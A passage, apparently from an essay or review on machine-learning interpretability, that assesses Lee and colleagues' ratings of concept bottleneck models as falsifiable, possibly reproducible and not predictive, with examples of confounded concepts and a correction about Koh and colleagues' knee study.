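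They illustrate the second requirement with a translation model trained on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A unit in the model that responds to "doctor" responds equally to "man", and no training example can show which name is right. The species-level bird labels create the same problem for wings and tails.

Lee and colleagues rate CBMs as falsifiable, possibly reproducible and not predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and part of the support for CBMs rests on a misreading of the knee study by Koh and colleagues. Lee and colleagues say that domain experts edited the model's predictions in that study, but a program supplied the corrections.

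The first rating seems right. "This model uses only whether each concept is present" is a testable claim, and the own-answer control showed that it is false for the label-free CBMs. The third rating is more doubtful, because a developer who read the robot model's list of concepts and knew that other kinds of feet existed could have predicted, before any test, which robots it would get wrong, but could not have done so with the black box.
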